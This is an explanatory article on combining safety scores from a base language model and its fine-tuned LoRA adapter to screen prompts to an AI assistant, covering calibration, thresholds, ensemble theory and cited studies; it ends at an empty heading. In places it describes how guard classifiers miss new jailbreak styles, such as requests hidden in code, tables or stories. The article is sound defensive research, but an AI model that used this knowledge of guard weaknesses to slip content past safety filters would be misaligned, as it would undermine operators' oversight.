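# Averaging the safety scores of a base model and its fine-tuned adapter: how it works and when it helps

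## What a base model, an adapter and a safety score are

Averaging the safety scores of a base model and its fine-tuned adapter is a method for deciding whether to let an input through to an AI system. One language model rates the input twice, once on its own and once with an adapter, a small trained add-on that specialises it in recognising harmful inputs. Each rating is a number from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the input if the mean of the two is high enough. Each part of the method is in ordinary use, but no published study appears to have averaged a base model with its own adapter for safety scoring, so most of the evidence comes from related experiments.

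A bank has a chat assistant on its website. One customer asks how to get into a safe-deposit box after its owner has died. Another user pastes in a page of role-play that ends with a request for a text message, in the bank's name, telling people to confirm their passwords. The service has to allow or block each prompt before its main model starts to answer. Usually a guard model makes that decision. A guard model classifies another model's inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025), a paper from the guardrail vendor FutureAGI, lists two other uses for a guard, which are checking the main model's replies and limiting which actions an agent may take. The bank example involves only the check on incoming prompts.

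Here, "base model" means the model before any training on the safety task. It is often a chat model that has already had plenty of training in following instructions and some in refusing harmful ones. Much of the literature instead uses the term for a model that has only been pretrained. Switching the adapter on turns the base model into the tuned model.

### Reading a score off a verdict

At each step, a language model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. To get a safety rating from these probabilities, the service puts the user's prompt inside a question with a one-word answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) sets out a template that many later guards resemble: a task description, a numbered list of unsafe categories, the conversation,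 and an instruction that the first line of the answer must read "safe" or "unsafe". Each of those words is a single token for the Llama Guard model, so the score can be taken from the probabilities at that one position.

Some probability always leaks to other tokens, such as a capitalised variant or the first word of a lecture. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep only the label words and renormalise. If u is the logit of "unsafe" and v the logit of "safe", then

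score = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v))

Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.54, "safe" 0.06, and everything else 0.40. The score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 1.5 gives 0.82, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) applies the same formula to the words "Yes" and "No", with two extra settings: a temperature that divides the log-likelihoods and a constant that pulls the result towards one half. Its published results use neither setting. Google's stated reason for producing a probability is that an operator who receives only a verdict cannot choose how strict to be. Google also scored candidate training examples with an earlier Gemma model before any safety tuning. It used these scores to select examples for human raters, mostly those near 0.5, and not as half of an average.

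Some base models can't distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones well enough for that score to be worth averaging in. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared the two label words in models with no safety training. Two models with 400 million parameters reached 51.5% and 48.0% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on unsafe prompts and the accuracy on safe ones, so guessing gives 50%. Ministral 3 8B Instruct reached 78.9%. It is about twenty times larger, but it also had instruction training and a system prompt, so size may not fully explain the difference.

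Many tuned classifiers get a number out of a language model another way, by adding a small new layer called a classification head. Just before the model picks a token, it holds a long vector of numbers that represents the text so far. The head maps this vector to two logits, one for safe and one for unsafe, and softmax converts them to probabilities. In the models that Alderete and colleagues trained, the vector has 1,024 entries. Switching their decoder from a head to a generated verdict changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

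Whether a score comes from a head or from verdict words does matter for averaging, though. A new head starts with random weights and is useless until someone trains it, so the base model's score has to come from its verdict words. If the tuned model's score comes from a head, both scores run from 0 to 1, but a 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each because they are produced differently.

### What makes a score good

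For example, a classifier might give four unsafe prompts scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six harmless prompts scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

The service blocks any prompt that scores at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it blocks three of the four unsafe prompts, for a recall of 0.75, and one of the six harmless ones, for a false positive rate of about 0.17. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises recall to 1 but doubles the false positive rate to about 0.33. Moving the threshold trades recall against false positives, but it can't correct scores that rank harmless prompts above unsafe ones.

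AUROC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Here the unsafe prompt scores higher in 21 of the 24 such pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each prompt's score and its true label, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Lower is better. The Brier score for the ten prompts is 0.145, compared with 0.25 for a classifier that always answers 0.5.

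Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC stays at 0.875. But the Brier score worsens to about 0.21, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks nothing because the highest score is now 0.45. Halving damages calibration, the match between scores and frequencies. If a calibrated classifier scores 100 prompts at 0.8, about 80 of them are unsafe. A service with a single classifier can work around poor calibration by adjusting its threshold. Poor calibration is more of a problem in an average, which adds the scores together, because a member with inflated scores has more influence than its skill justifies.

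Guard models have inflated scores. Liu and colleagues measured the expected calibration error of nine of them on twelve datasets. They sorted each model's predictions into bins by confidence, then averaged the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. WildGuard, the best of the guards at rating prompts, had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points. On one test set, WildGuard and two versions of Llama Guard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one fitted number.

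### The adapter and its off switch

Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight in a model and leaves the owner with a second model as large as the first. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids that. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze W and train a correction beside it:

h = Wx + (α/r) BAx

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is small. The fraction α/r is a fixed scaling factor. When d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. Training starts with B at zero, so the correction is also zero and the tuned model is initially identical to the base model. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35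 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

Removing the second term from every adapted layer leaves h = Wx, which restores the base model exactly because training never changed W. BA can be added to W after training, which saves a little time on each input, and subtracted later. But when both models are used as scorers, it is simpler to keep W and BA separate. Both models can then run from one stored set of base weights and an adapter file that may be thousands of times smaller.

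*LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) uses this switch to build a guard for devices such as phones, which don't have enough memory to run a chat model and a separate guard of the same size. It adds rank-32 adapters and a classification head to three Llama chat models, and trains both additions on BeaverTails, a collection of about 30,000 prompt-and-reply pairs with human harm labels. The system produces a harm score when the adapter is on and the classification head is connected. Turning the adapter off and reconnecting the original output layer restores the original chat model, so the safety training cannot have reduced its ability to chat. The guard adds between 3 and 10 million parameters, while a standalone Llama Guard 3 needs 1 or 8 billion.

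LoRA-Guard chats with the adapter off and scores with it on, and does not average scores. But a service could also ask the model for a verdict with the adapter off, and Elesedy and colleagues tested something close to that as a baseline. The results look very poor. Asked whether BeaverTails examples were harmful, the plain 8B chat model flagged 71% of the harmless ones and the 3B model flagged 99%. The LoRA-Guard built on the 8B model flagged 15%, with a recall of 0.88.

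The base model may still be useful despite those figures, because the baseline parsed only its written answer and discarded the probabilities behind it. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything may still assign "yes" a higher probability for harmful cases than for harmless ones, and a different threshold would then separate the two better. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured this ordering for four prompted models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, AUROC varied widely with the choice of model, from 0.57, barely better than guessing, to 0.86.

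Although the base model and the tuned model share weights, computing both scores requires two full passes over the prompt. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. An ordinary LoRA adapter changes those results from the first token on, so the tuned model cannot reuse the base model's cache.

At IBM, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Activated LoRA*. Their adapter switches on only at a short instruction placed after the text, so both models process everything before that point identically and can reuse each other's cache for it. In their tests of adapters that check a model's answer, this made the checking step as much as 35 times faster than with ordinary LoRA. However, the adapter can't change how the model represents the prompt, which reduces its capacity,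 and it sometimes needs a higher rank to compensate. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025) adds this cache sharing to vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. Neither paper averages scores, but the method could be used to process the prompt once and then run two short continuations, one with the adapter and one without.

### What the adapter gains and may lose

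Test inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution. Inputs that differ from it in source, style or type of attack are out-of-distribution.

An adapter improves a base model's safety classification on data similar to the adapter's training data. Krishna and colleagues tuned their four models with LoRA on each dataset separately. On Aegis 2.0, a set of user prompts with human safety labels, the prompted base models had AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.87. The tuned versions had AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.94, and the weakest base models gained the most.

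A tuned guard can perform much worse on prompts unlike its training data. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, the same 8B LoRA-Guard that had caught 88% of harmful examples caught 56%, and its false positive rate rose from 15% to 51%, so it was blocking harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling something unsafe. That would explain the extra false positives but not the extra misses, since a lower threshold should reduce misses. The change of format may have contributed, because the training examples included replies and the new ones did not. Alderete and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their small tuned classifiers roughly matched or beat a prompted 8B model on familiar prompts but trailed it by 8 to 23 points on synthetic jailbreaks. However, that 8B model was much larger than the classifiers and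 was not their base model.

The adapter improves performance on its training data but may reduce it elsewhere, while the base model stays unchanged in the same memory. In the bank example, suppose the tuned model scores the safe-deposit question at 0.80 and the base model scores it at 0.10. The mean is 0.45, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the customer gets an answer. But if the request for a phishing message received the same two scores, averaging would let through an attack that the tuned model alone would have stopped. This raises the question of whether keeping the base model's score helps more often than it hurts, and on which inputs.

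## How two scores are calibrated, averaged and turned into a decision

Whether the base model's score helps depends partly on how the service combines it with the tuned model's score. The closest published method is in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022). The paper combines pairs of models, mostly image classifiers. Each pair has a standard model, which was usually more accurate on familiar data, and a robust model, which was more accurate on unfamiliar data. In a guard, the tuned model corresponds to the standard model and the base model to the robust one, provided that the base model is more accurate on unfamiliar prompts.

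Their algorithm has three lines. Calibrate the standard model on in-distribution data, calibrate the robust model on in-distribution data too, then add the two sets of class probabilities and answer with the class that has the larger total. With two classes, this amounts to averaging the safety scores and blocking at 0.5. A service usually wants to choose its own false positive rate, so it also has to set a threshold. The full procedure is then:

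1. Collect labelled prompts that the adapter never trained on, and score each one with both models.
2. Fit one temperature for the tuned model and another for the base model.
3. Divide each model's logits by its temperature, convert them to scores and take the mean.
4. Find the threshold on the mean that gives an acceptable false positive rate.
5. Measure recall and the false positive rate on prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

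The prompts have to be new to the adapter because the tuned model is more accurate on its own training examples than it will be on live traffic. A temperature chosen on those examples would leave its scores inflated. Both scores should also come from the logits of the verdict words, which always give a number, rather than from a written answer. When Alderete and colleagues had a prompted 8B model write out its verdict, 12% of its answers on a set of forum prompts named neither label.

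### Fitting the temperatures

Let z be the gap between a model's "unsafe" logit and its "safe" logit. With a temperature T, the score is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. Neither moves a score across 0.5, so a single model's decisions at that threshold stay the same.

There are two common ways to choose T. One is to minimise the log loss, which is the sum over the held-out examples of −log(the probability the model gave to the true label), as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) do in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*. The other, used by Kumar and colleagues, is to match confidence to accuracy. They take the probability of the more likely label, which is max(p, 1 − p) with two classes, average it over the held-out examples, and search for the T at which this average equals the share of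 examples the model gets right. A model that is right 90% of the time with an average confidence of 98% gets a T above 1. For them, 500 labelled examples were enough, since they fit only one number per model.

Papers on ensembles disagree about whether to calibrate before or after averaging. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) recommends averaging first and then applying one temperature, and reports that the order matters. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) found little difference, and so did Fredsgaard and Schmidt when they compared that approach with one shared temperature for all members. But these papers mainly studied networks of the same design trained from different random starts, which all need roughly the same correction, whereas a base model and its tuned version may need opposite corrections. Kumar and colleagues point out that an ensemble can still work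 well when its members are miscalibrated by the same amount, but works poorly when one is much worse calibrated than the other. A temperature applied after averaging can't fix this, because it rescales the mean without changing how the prompts rank, so it affects decisions only in the way that moving the threshold would.

A temperature also can't correct a model that leans towards one answer. Suppose a base model gives harmless prompts a gap of 2 and harmful ones a gap of 4. Both scores stay above 0.5 at every temperature, but subtracting 3 from each gap would put only the harmless prompts below 0.5. The chat models that flagged most harmless examples in the LoRA-Guard tests may have had this problem. If such a model is right only about half the time, matching its confidence to its accuracy raises T until all its scores are near 0.5. The mean then ranks prompts almost exactly as the tuned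 model does, so including the base model makes little difference.

Platt scaling avoids this by fitting an offset as well as a slope, so that p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b))). Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It estimates the model's bias toward one label from its answer to an input with no content, then removes that bias. Liu and colleagues found contextual calibration effective for guards that rate prompts, while temperature scaling worked better for guards that rate replies.

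### Setting the threshold

The combined score is

s = (p_tuned + p_base) / 2

A service could instead choose the weights that give the best accuracy on its held-out prompts. But those prompts usually resemble the adapter's training data, where the tuned model is strongest, so the tuned model would get most of the weight. The base model would then have little influence on unfamiliar prompts, which it was included to handle. Kumar and colleagues found that weights chosen this way did worse on unfamiliar data, on average, than equal weights with calibrated models.

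A threshold chosen for the tuned model won't suit the mean. If that threshold was 0.9, the mean can reach it only when the base model's score is at least 0.8, so keeping it would block far fewer prompts. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an averaged prediction is never more confident than its members are on average, and that averaging calibrated members tends to produce an underconfident result.

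To set a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the service sorts the mean scores of 1,000 harmless held-out prompts from highest to lowest and uses the tenth score as the threshold. If there are no ties, this blocks ten of the prompts. Because the estimate depends on so few blocked prompts, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.7%. Setting a strict threshold therefore takes much more data than fitting a temperature.

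Choosing a threshold by its false positive rate also avoids a problem that arises when unsafe prompts are rarer in live traffic than in the calibration data. If half of the calibration prompts are unsafe but only 1 in 100 live prompts is, a calibrated score of 0.8 greatly overstates the risk. That score means odds of 4 to 1 on the calibration data, which become 4 to 99 in live traffic, or a probability of about 4%. The false positive rate is calculated only from harmless prompts, so the proportion of unsafe ones doesn't affect it. However, it depends on which harmless prompts the service collected, and a threshold set on one kind of prompt often gives a different rate on another.

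### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. The tuned model is overconfident and has a temperature of 3. The base model is underconfident and has a temperature of 0.5. The service blocks a prompt if the mean is 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Tuned gap | Base gap | Tuned score | Base score | Mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless but alarming | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.818 | 0.047 | 0.432 | Allow |
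| New kind of attack | −6 | 0.75 | 0.119 | 0.818 | 0.468 | Allow |
| Familiar attack | 6 | −0.25 | 0.881 | 0.378 | 0.629 | Block |

The harmless prompt might come from a customer who asks how thieves empty other people's accounts because she wants to protect her own. The tuned model's gap of 4.5 becomes 1.5 after division by 3, for a score of 0.818. The base model's gap of −1.5 becomes −3, for a score of 0.047. The mean is 0.432, so she gets an answer. Without calibration, the scores would have been 0.989 and 0.182, with a mean of 0.586, and the service would have blocked her question.

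The average misses the new attack, although the base model alone would have stopped it. The miss happens because the tuned model rates the prompt as too safe. Calibration didn't cause it, since the uncalibrated mean is even lower, at 0.341. The average does catch the familiar attack, which the base model misses, so there is a reason not to use the base model alone.

A threshold of 0.45 on the calibrated means would classify all three prompts correctly, because both attacks score higher than the harmless prompt. No threshold on the uncalibrated means could do this, because the harmless prompt scores higher than the new attack. This doesn't justify choosing 0.45 in general, since it is easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the answers.

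### An average only settles disagreements

If both models and the mean use the same threshold t, averaging never produces a decision that neither model would have made alone. When both scores are at least t, the mean is also at least t, so the service blocks the prompt. When both scores are below t, the mean is too, so the service allows it. When one score is at least t and the other is below it, either decision matches that of one model.

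So an average can't catch an attack that both models miss, and it can't release a harmless prompt that both would block. At best, it is right whenever the models disagree. In those cases, the average falls on the same side of the threshold as the score farther from it. For the new attack above, the base model's score is 0.318 above the threshold and the tuned model's is 0.381 below it, so the average is slightly below the threshold and the attack is missed.

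The proof fails if the mean has its own threshold. Suppose each model alone blocks at 0.5 but the mean blocks at 0.4. A prompt that scores 0.45 with both models is then blocked, although neither model alone would have blocked it. Averaging scores thus lets two moderate scores lead to a block, which is an advantage over counting votes.

Something similar seems to have happened in the closest safety experiment, in *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026). Hazimeh and colleagues trained two small linear classifiers on the internal states of a single frozen model, rather than combining a base model with its adapter. The model was a diffusion language model, which writes by filling in masked positions rather than from left to right. One classifier reads the states at the prompt, and the other reads those at the still-empty positions of the reply. The detector takes a weighted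 average of their scores. Hazimeh and colleagues chose the weight and the threshold together on about 200 validation prompts and kept both fixed for every test.

On the LLaDA-8B model, 3.31% of attacks succeeded against the averaged score, compared with 3.74% against a rule that blocks a prompt if either classifier flags it. On attacks that hide a request inside code, a table or a story, the success rates were 14.4% and 18.9%, so the average apparently stopped some prompts that neither classifier had flagged. It also refused eight fewer of the 180 harmless prompts that only sound dangerous (15.6% compared with 20.0%).

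### Other ways to combine the scores

Blocking a prompt when either model flags it would catch both attacks in the worked example, but it would also block the customer. This rule keeps every correct block from both models, along with every false alarm. A service can raise both thresholds to reduce false alarms, but it then loses some of the extra recall. Requiring both models to flag a prompt misses any attack that only one of them flags, and in the example it would let all three prompts through.

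*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) works out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when one of the two scores applies and nobody knows which. That fits a guard reasonably well, because the tuned model's score is the one to use if a prompt resembles the adapter's training data, and otherwise the base model's may be better. Multiplying the odds is correct when the scores rest on independent evidence and start from the same prior. For scores of 0.3 and 0.8 this gives 0.63, while the mean is 0.55. But the base model and the tuned model share almost all their weights and read the same prompt, so multiplying would probably count much of the evidence twice.

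A third option is the logit mean, which averages the calibrated gaps, z/T, and converts the result back to a score. With two models and a threshold of 0.5, it always gives the same decision as the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean is at least 0.5 exactly when p_tuned is at least 1 − p_base. This is the same as the two calibrated gaps adding up to zero or more, which is also when the logit mean is at least 0.5. *Ensembles of Vision Transformers as a New Paradigm for Automated Classification* (2022) notes the same equivalence for two models and two classes. This equivalence explains why Kumar and colleagues got the same accuracy from both rules, to a tenth of a percentage point, on their two-class datasets.

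At any threshold other than 0.5, averaging the probabilities and averaging the logits can give different decisions. A prompt that scores 0.99 with one model and 0.30 with the other has an ordinary mean of 0.645 and a logit mean, converted back to a probability, of 0.87. A prompt that scores 0.70 with both models gets 0.70 under either rule, so the two rules rank these prompts in opposite orders.

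Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle which rule is better. *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (2026) combined networks trained on different kinds of input, such as sound and video. On one dataset, the logit mean was the most accurate at every ensemble size from two to eight, followed by the mean of calibrated probabilities and then the mean of uncalibrated ones. That supports calibrating, but the task had more than two classes. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined repeated forecasts of yes-or-no questions and found that the logit mean did not consistently beat the ordinary mean. The ordinary mean's Brier score is guaranteed to be no worse than the average of its members' Brier scores. The logit mean has no such guarantee, though it keeps scores more extreme when the members agree.

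For a guard, the bigger concern with the logit mean is that one very low score can outweigh a high one. Suppose the tuned model gives an unfamiliar attack 0.001 and the base model gives it 0.99. The ordinary mean is about 0.50 and the logit mean is 0.24, so a service that blocks at 0.4 would stop the attack with the ordinary mean and miss it with the logit mean. The base model is included to correct this kind of confident mistake on unfamiliar input, so the ordinary mean looks like the safer default.

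A cascade saves time by running the second model only when the first model's score is inconclusive. The service might run the tuned model first, allow anything below 0.15, block anything above 0.95, and run the base model on the rest. If a fifth of prompts fall in the middle, it runs 1.2 passes per prompt on average. The base model can correct the tuned model's mistakes only if their scores fall between the two thresholds. The tuned model scores the new attack at 0.119, so the service allows it without running the base model, and lowering the threshold on the mean wouldn't help.

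### Changing one classifier instead

The simplest alternative is to run the tuned model alone, which takes one pass and needs one threshold. In the worked example, it blocks the customer and misses the new attack. Moving its threshold doesn't help, because catching the attack requires a threshold of 0.119 or lower, which would still block the customer, who scores 0.818.

Retraining the adapter can teach the guard about an attack that both models miss, which averaging can't do. Retraining needs labelled examples of that attack, so it usually comes after the attack has already worked on someone. The result also varies with the random seed. Alderete and colleagues list ten runs of one LoRA classifier that differed only in seed, and balanced accuracy on familiar prompts ranged from 77.7% to 84.6%. When they trained all the weights instead, fifteen runs stayed between 83.9% and 85.2%. A service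 that retrains an adapter should probably train several, keep the one that does best on held-out prompts, and then set its temperature and threshold again.

The alternative most easily confused with averaging is to run the adapter at partial strength. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took a weighted average of the weights of an image model before and after fine-tuning, which improved its accuracy on unfamiliar images. For a LoRA adapter this only means multiplying the correction by a number c between 0 and 1:

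h = Wx + c(α/r) BAx

Setting c to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when no other information is available. The result is a single model, so each input needs only one forward pass.

But a half-strength adapter's score is not the mean of the two models' scores. A network's output isn't proportional to its weights, so averaging two models' weights generally doesn't average their outputs. If an output were the square of a single weight, for example, weights of 0 and 2 would give outputs of 0 and 4, which average 2, but the halfway weight of 1 would give an output of 1. The two methods match only when fine-tuning changes nothing except the final linear layer, and even then the half-strength adapter matches an average of logits. So the proof about disagreements doesn't apply here. A half-strength adapter might catch an attack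 that both models miss, or block a prompt that both would allow, and only testing can show which happens more often.

### The cost of a second pass

Averaging takes about twice the computation of a single classifier, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The two passes don't depend on each other, so with spare hardware they can run in parallel, and the user waits only for the slower one.

If the task description and the list of unsafe categories come before the user's prompt and never change, each model can process them once and reuse the results for later prompts. With an activated adapter, the two models can also share those results.

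Sharing more of the computation may make the scores less useful, though. Hazimeh and colleagues also built a detector that gets both scores from one pass instead of two. With this detector, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.31% to 4.17% overall, and from 8.6% to 26.9% on one attack designed for diffusion models. Refusals on ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions rose from 0.74% to 4.63%. Their two classifiers differ from a base model and its adapter, so the size of the loss may differ too. A service that shares passes to save time should still test the shared version separately.

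## What theory says about when averaging helps

Averaging changes a decision only when the two models disagree, so the theory is mostly about how much they disagree and which is right when they do. One result, which holds without any assumptions about the models, gives the Brier score of the average from the two models' Brier scores and the distance between their safety scores.

### The Brier score of an average

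Take one prompt with true label y (1 or 0), and let a = p_tuned − y and b = p_base − y be the errors of the two models. The average has an error of (a + b)/2, and multiplying out both sides confirms that

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4

The label cancels out of a − b, which is just the difference between the two scores. Taking the mean over all prompts gives

B_avg = (B_tuned + B_base)/2 − D/4

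where each B is a Brier score and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' scores. Krogh and Vedelsby published the general identity in the 1990s for models that predict quantities. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, write it out for yes-or-no questions and any number of members.

D is never negative, so the average is never worse than the midpoint of the two Brier scores. That is a weak guarantee, because a service could simply run the better model. If B₁ is the lower of the two scores and B₂ the higher, then B_avg is below B₁ only when

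B₂ − B₁ < D/2

Suppose the base model has a Brier score of 0.20 and the tuned model 0.12, and let D be the mean squared difference between their safety scores. Averaging the safety scores gives a Brier score of 0.16 − D/4. If D is 0.10, the result is 0.135, which is worse than the tuned model alone. If D is 0.20, the result is 0.11, which is better. Both are large disagreements, with the two safety scores typically differing by about 0.32 in the first case and 0.45 in the second.

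D also can't exceed the sum of the two Brier scores, because each model's scores lie between 0 and 1 and so both models err in the same direction on any given prompt. The average's Brier score is therefore at least a quarter of that sum, so an equal-weight average can't beat the better model if the other model's Brier score is three or more times as high. For example, a base model whose calibrated scores are all near 0.5 has a Brier score of about 0.25, so averaging it equally with a tuned model that scores 0.08 can't improve on the tuned model.

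*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves the identity for any weights. With weight w on the tuned model, the last term becomes w(1 − w)D. Some average with w below 1 then beats the tuned model whenever the gap is less than D, whereas equal weights require a gap less than D/2. In the example with a D of 0.10, the best weight is 0.9, but the resulting score of 0.119 is barely better than the tuned model's 0.12. The best weight also depends on the gap, which may be quite different on unfamiliar prompts.

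A service can measure D on unlabelled live traffic, but it needs labels to measure the gap. A large D isn't good in itself. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) notes that making members more diverse can also raise their average error. For example, adding random noise with variance v to the base model's score raises both D and the base model's Brier score by v, and it raises the Brier score of the averaged prediction by v/4.

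Aitchison and colleagues show how much disagreement can matter when the members are about equally accurate. They had five language models forecast 113 yes-or-no questions, then tried all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best team included Grok 4, which ranked third on its own. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. In the best team, two of the five forecasts came from a fine-tuned model, although its own base model wasn't among the candidates. The teams were chosen and scored on the same questions, with no confidence intervals, so the ranking of these differences is more trustworthy than their sizes.

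They used a logarithmic score rather than the Brier score. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extends the identity to other measures of error, including the logarithmic score. But none of these results is about blocking decisions. If averaging raises the scores of a set of missed attacks from 0.01 to 0.30, the Brier score improves a lot, but all of the attacks still fall below a blocking threshold of 0.5.

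### When the base model's score adds nothing

Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so the tuned model's score may already reflect everything useful in the base model's score. In that case, averaging the two makes the score worse. The table shows an invented example with four equal-sized groups of prompts.

| Group | Base score | Tuned score | Mean | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% |
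| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 90% |

Both models are calibrated. The base model gives groups 1 and 2 the same score, 0.3, and 30% of the prompts in the two groups combined are unsafe. The tuned model gives the two groups different scores. The Brier score is 0.21 for the base model, 0.17 for the tuned model, and 0.18 when their safety scores are averaged. D is 0.04.

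The same result holds whenever both models are calibrated and the base model's score adds no information to the tuned model's. The gap between their Brier scores is then exactly D. Averaging helps only when the gap is below D/2, so the average's Brier score is always D/4 higher (worse) than the tuned model's. So on familiar prompts, averaging two calibrated scores improves on the tuned model's Brier score only if fine-tuning has lost information that the base model's score still contains.

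Fine-tuning can also do damage by fitting the noise in its training labels. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) analyse this in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning* for a linear model, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. They use "bias" for the pretrained model's error from not having learned the new task. The fully fine-tuned model has less bias, but it has also learned random mistakes in the data, and they call the resulting error "variance". Averaging the two models brings back some bias and removes some variance.

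A stripped-down version shows the trade. Suppose the pretrained model has a squared error of 4, the fine-tuned model has a squared error of 1, and their errors are unrelated. With a weight of τ on the fine-tuned model, the average has a squared error of

4(1 − τ)² + τ²

At a weight of 0.8 this comes to 0.8, which beats the fine-tuned model, but at equal weights it is 1.25, which doesn't. Hao and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. It guarantees an improvement on the fine-tuning task for a range of weights up to 1, but that range doesn't necessarily include 0.5.

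The guarantee also requires that the fine-tuning was only weakly regularised, meaning that the weights were only loosely held near their starting values. Stopping training early has much the same effect as regularisation. Safety labels are noisy enough for an adapter to overfit them, but averaging may do little to improve a carefully trained adapter on familiar prompts. The case for keeping the base model's score is stronger on unfamiliar prompts.

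### If the two scores were independent evidence

Kumar and colleagues start from the opposite extreme, assuming that the two models' outputs are independent once the label is fixed. For example, a harmless prompt that the tuned model scores too high would be no more likely than any other harmless prompt to get a high score from the base model.

Under this assumption, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt is unsafe:

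odds given both scores = (odds from tuned score × odds from base score) / prior odds

The prior odds come from the share of unsafe prompts in the data. If half are unsafe, the prior odds are 1 and don't affect the product, so multiplying the odds is the same as adding the calibrated logits. The sum then gives the exact probability for each prompt. So no other way of combining the two outputs can make fewer errors on familiar data, as Kumar and colleagues prove in their first proposition.

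Suppose two calibrated models score every prompt either 0.2 or 0.8, and half the prompts are unsafe. A score of 0.8 means the odds that a prompt is unsafe are 4 to 1. If both models give 0.8 and their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, while the ordinary mean is still 0.8. Both rules make the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but at other thresholds summing the log-odds works better because it ranks prompts better when the evidence is independent. The proposition therefore supports the ordinary mean only for a service that blocks at 0.5.

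The proposition also needs a correction when the classes are unbalanced. If one prompt in five is unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 4, and a score of 0.5 means a prompt is much riskier than a typical one. Two independent scores of 0.5 therefore combine to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, but their mean is only 0.5.

Calibration matters because an overconfident member can outweigh the other. Suppose the calibrated logit gap is −1 for the tuned model and 3 for the base model. The sum is 2, so the service blocks the prompt. If the tuned model's gaps are all ten times too large, the sum is −7 and the service allows the prompt. As the inflation grows, the ensemble's decisions become identical to the tuned model's.

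Kumar and colleagues trace this overconfidence to training. Once a large network fits all its training examples, it can keep reducing its training loss by increasing the size of its weights, which also raises its confidence. The adapter goes through this process on safety labels and the base model doesn't, so the tuned model is more likely to dominate the average. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in an image model that was well calibrated after pretraining but highly overconfident on unfamiliar images after fine-tuning.

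Temperature scaling on familiar data only partly solves the problem. After Kumar and colleagues calibrated their models, the average calibration error of the standard models was 1.6% on familiar data and 11.3% on unfamiliar data. For the robust models, it was 2.3% and 6.8%. In some cases the standard model was more confident than the robust one but less accurate.

### Cues that go missing, weaken or reverse

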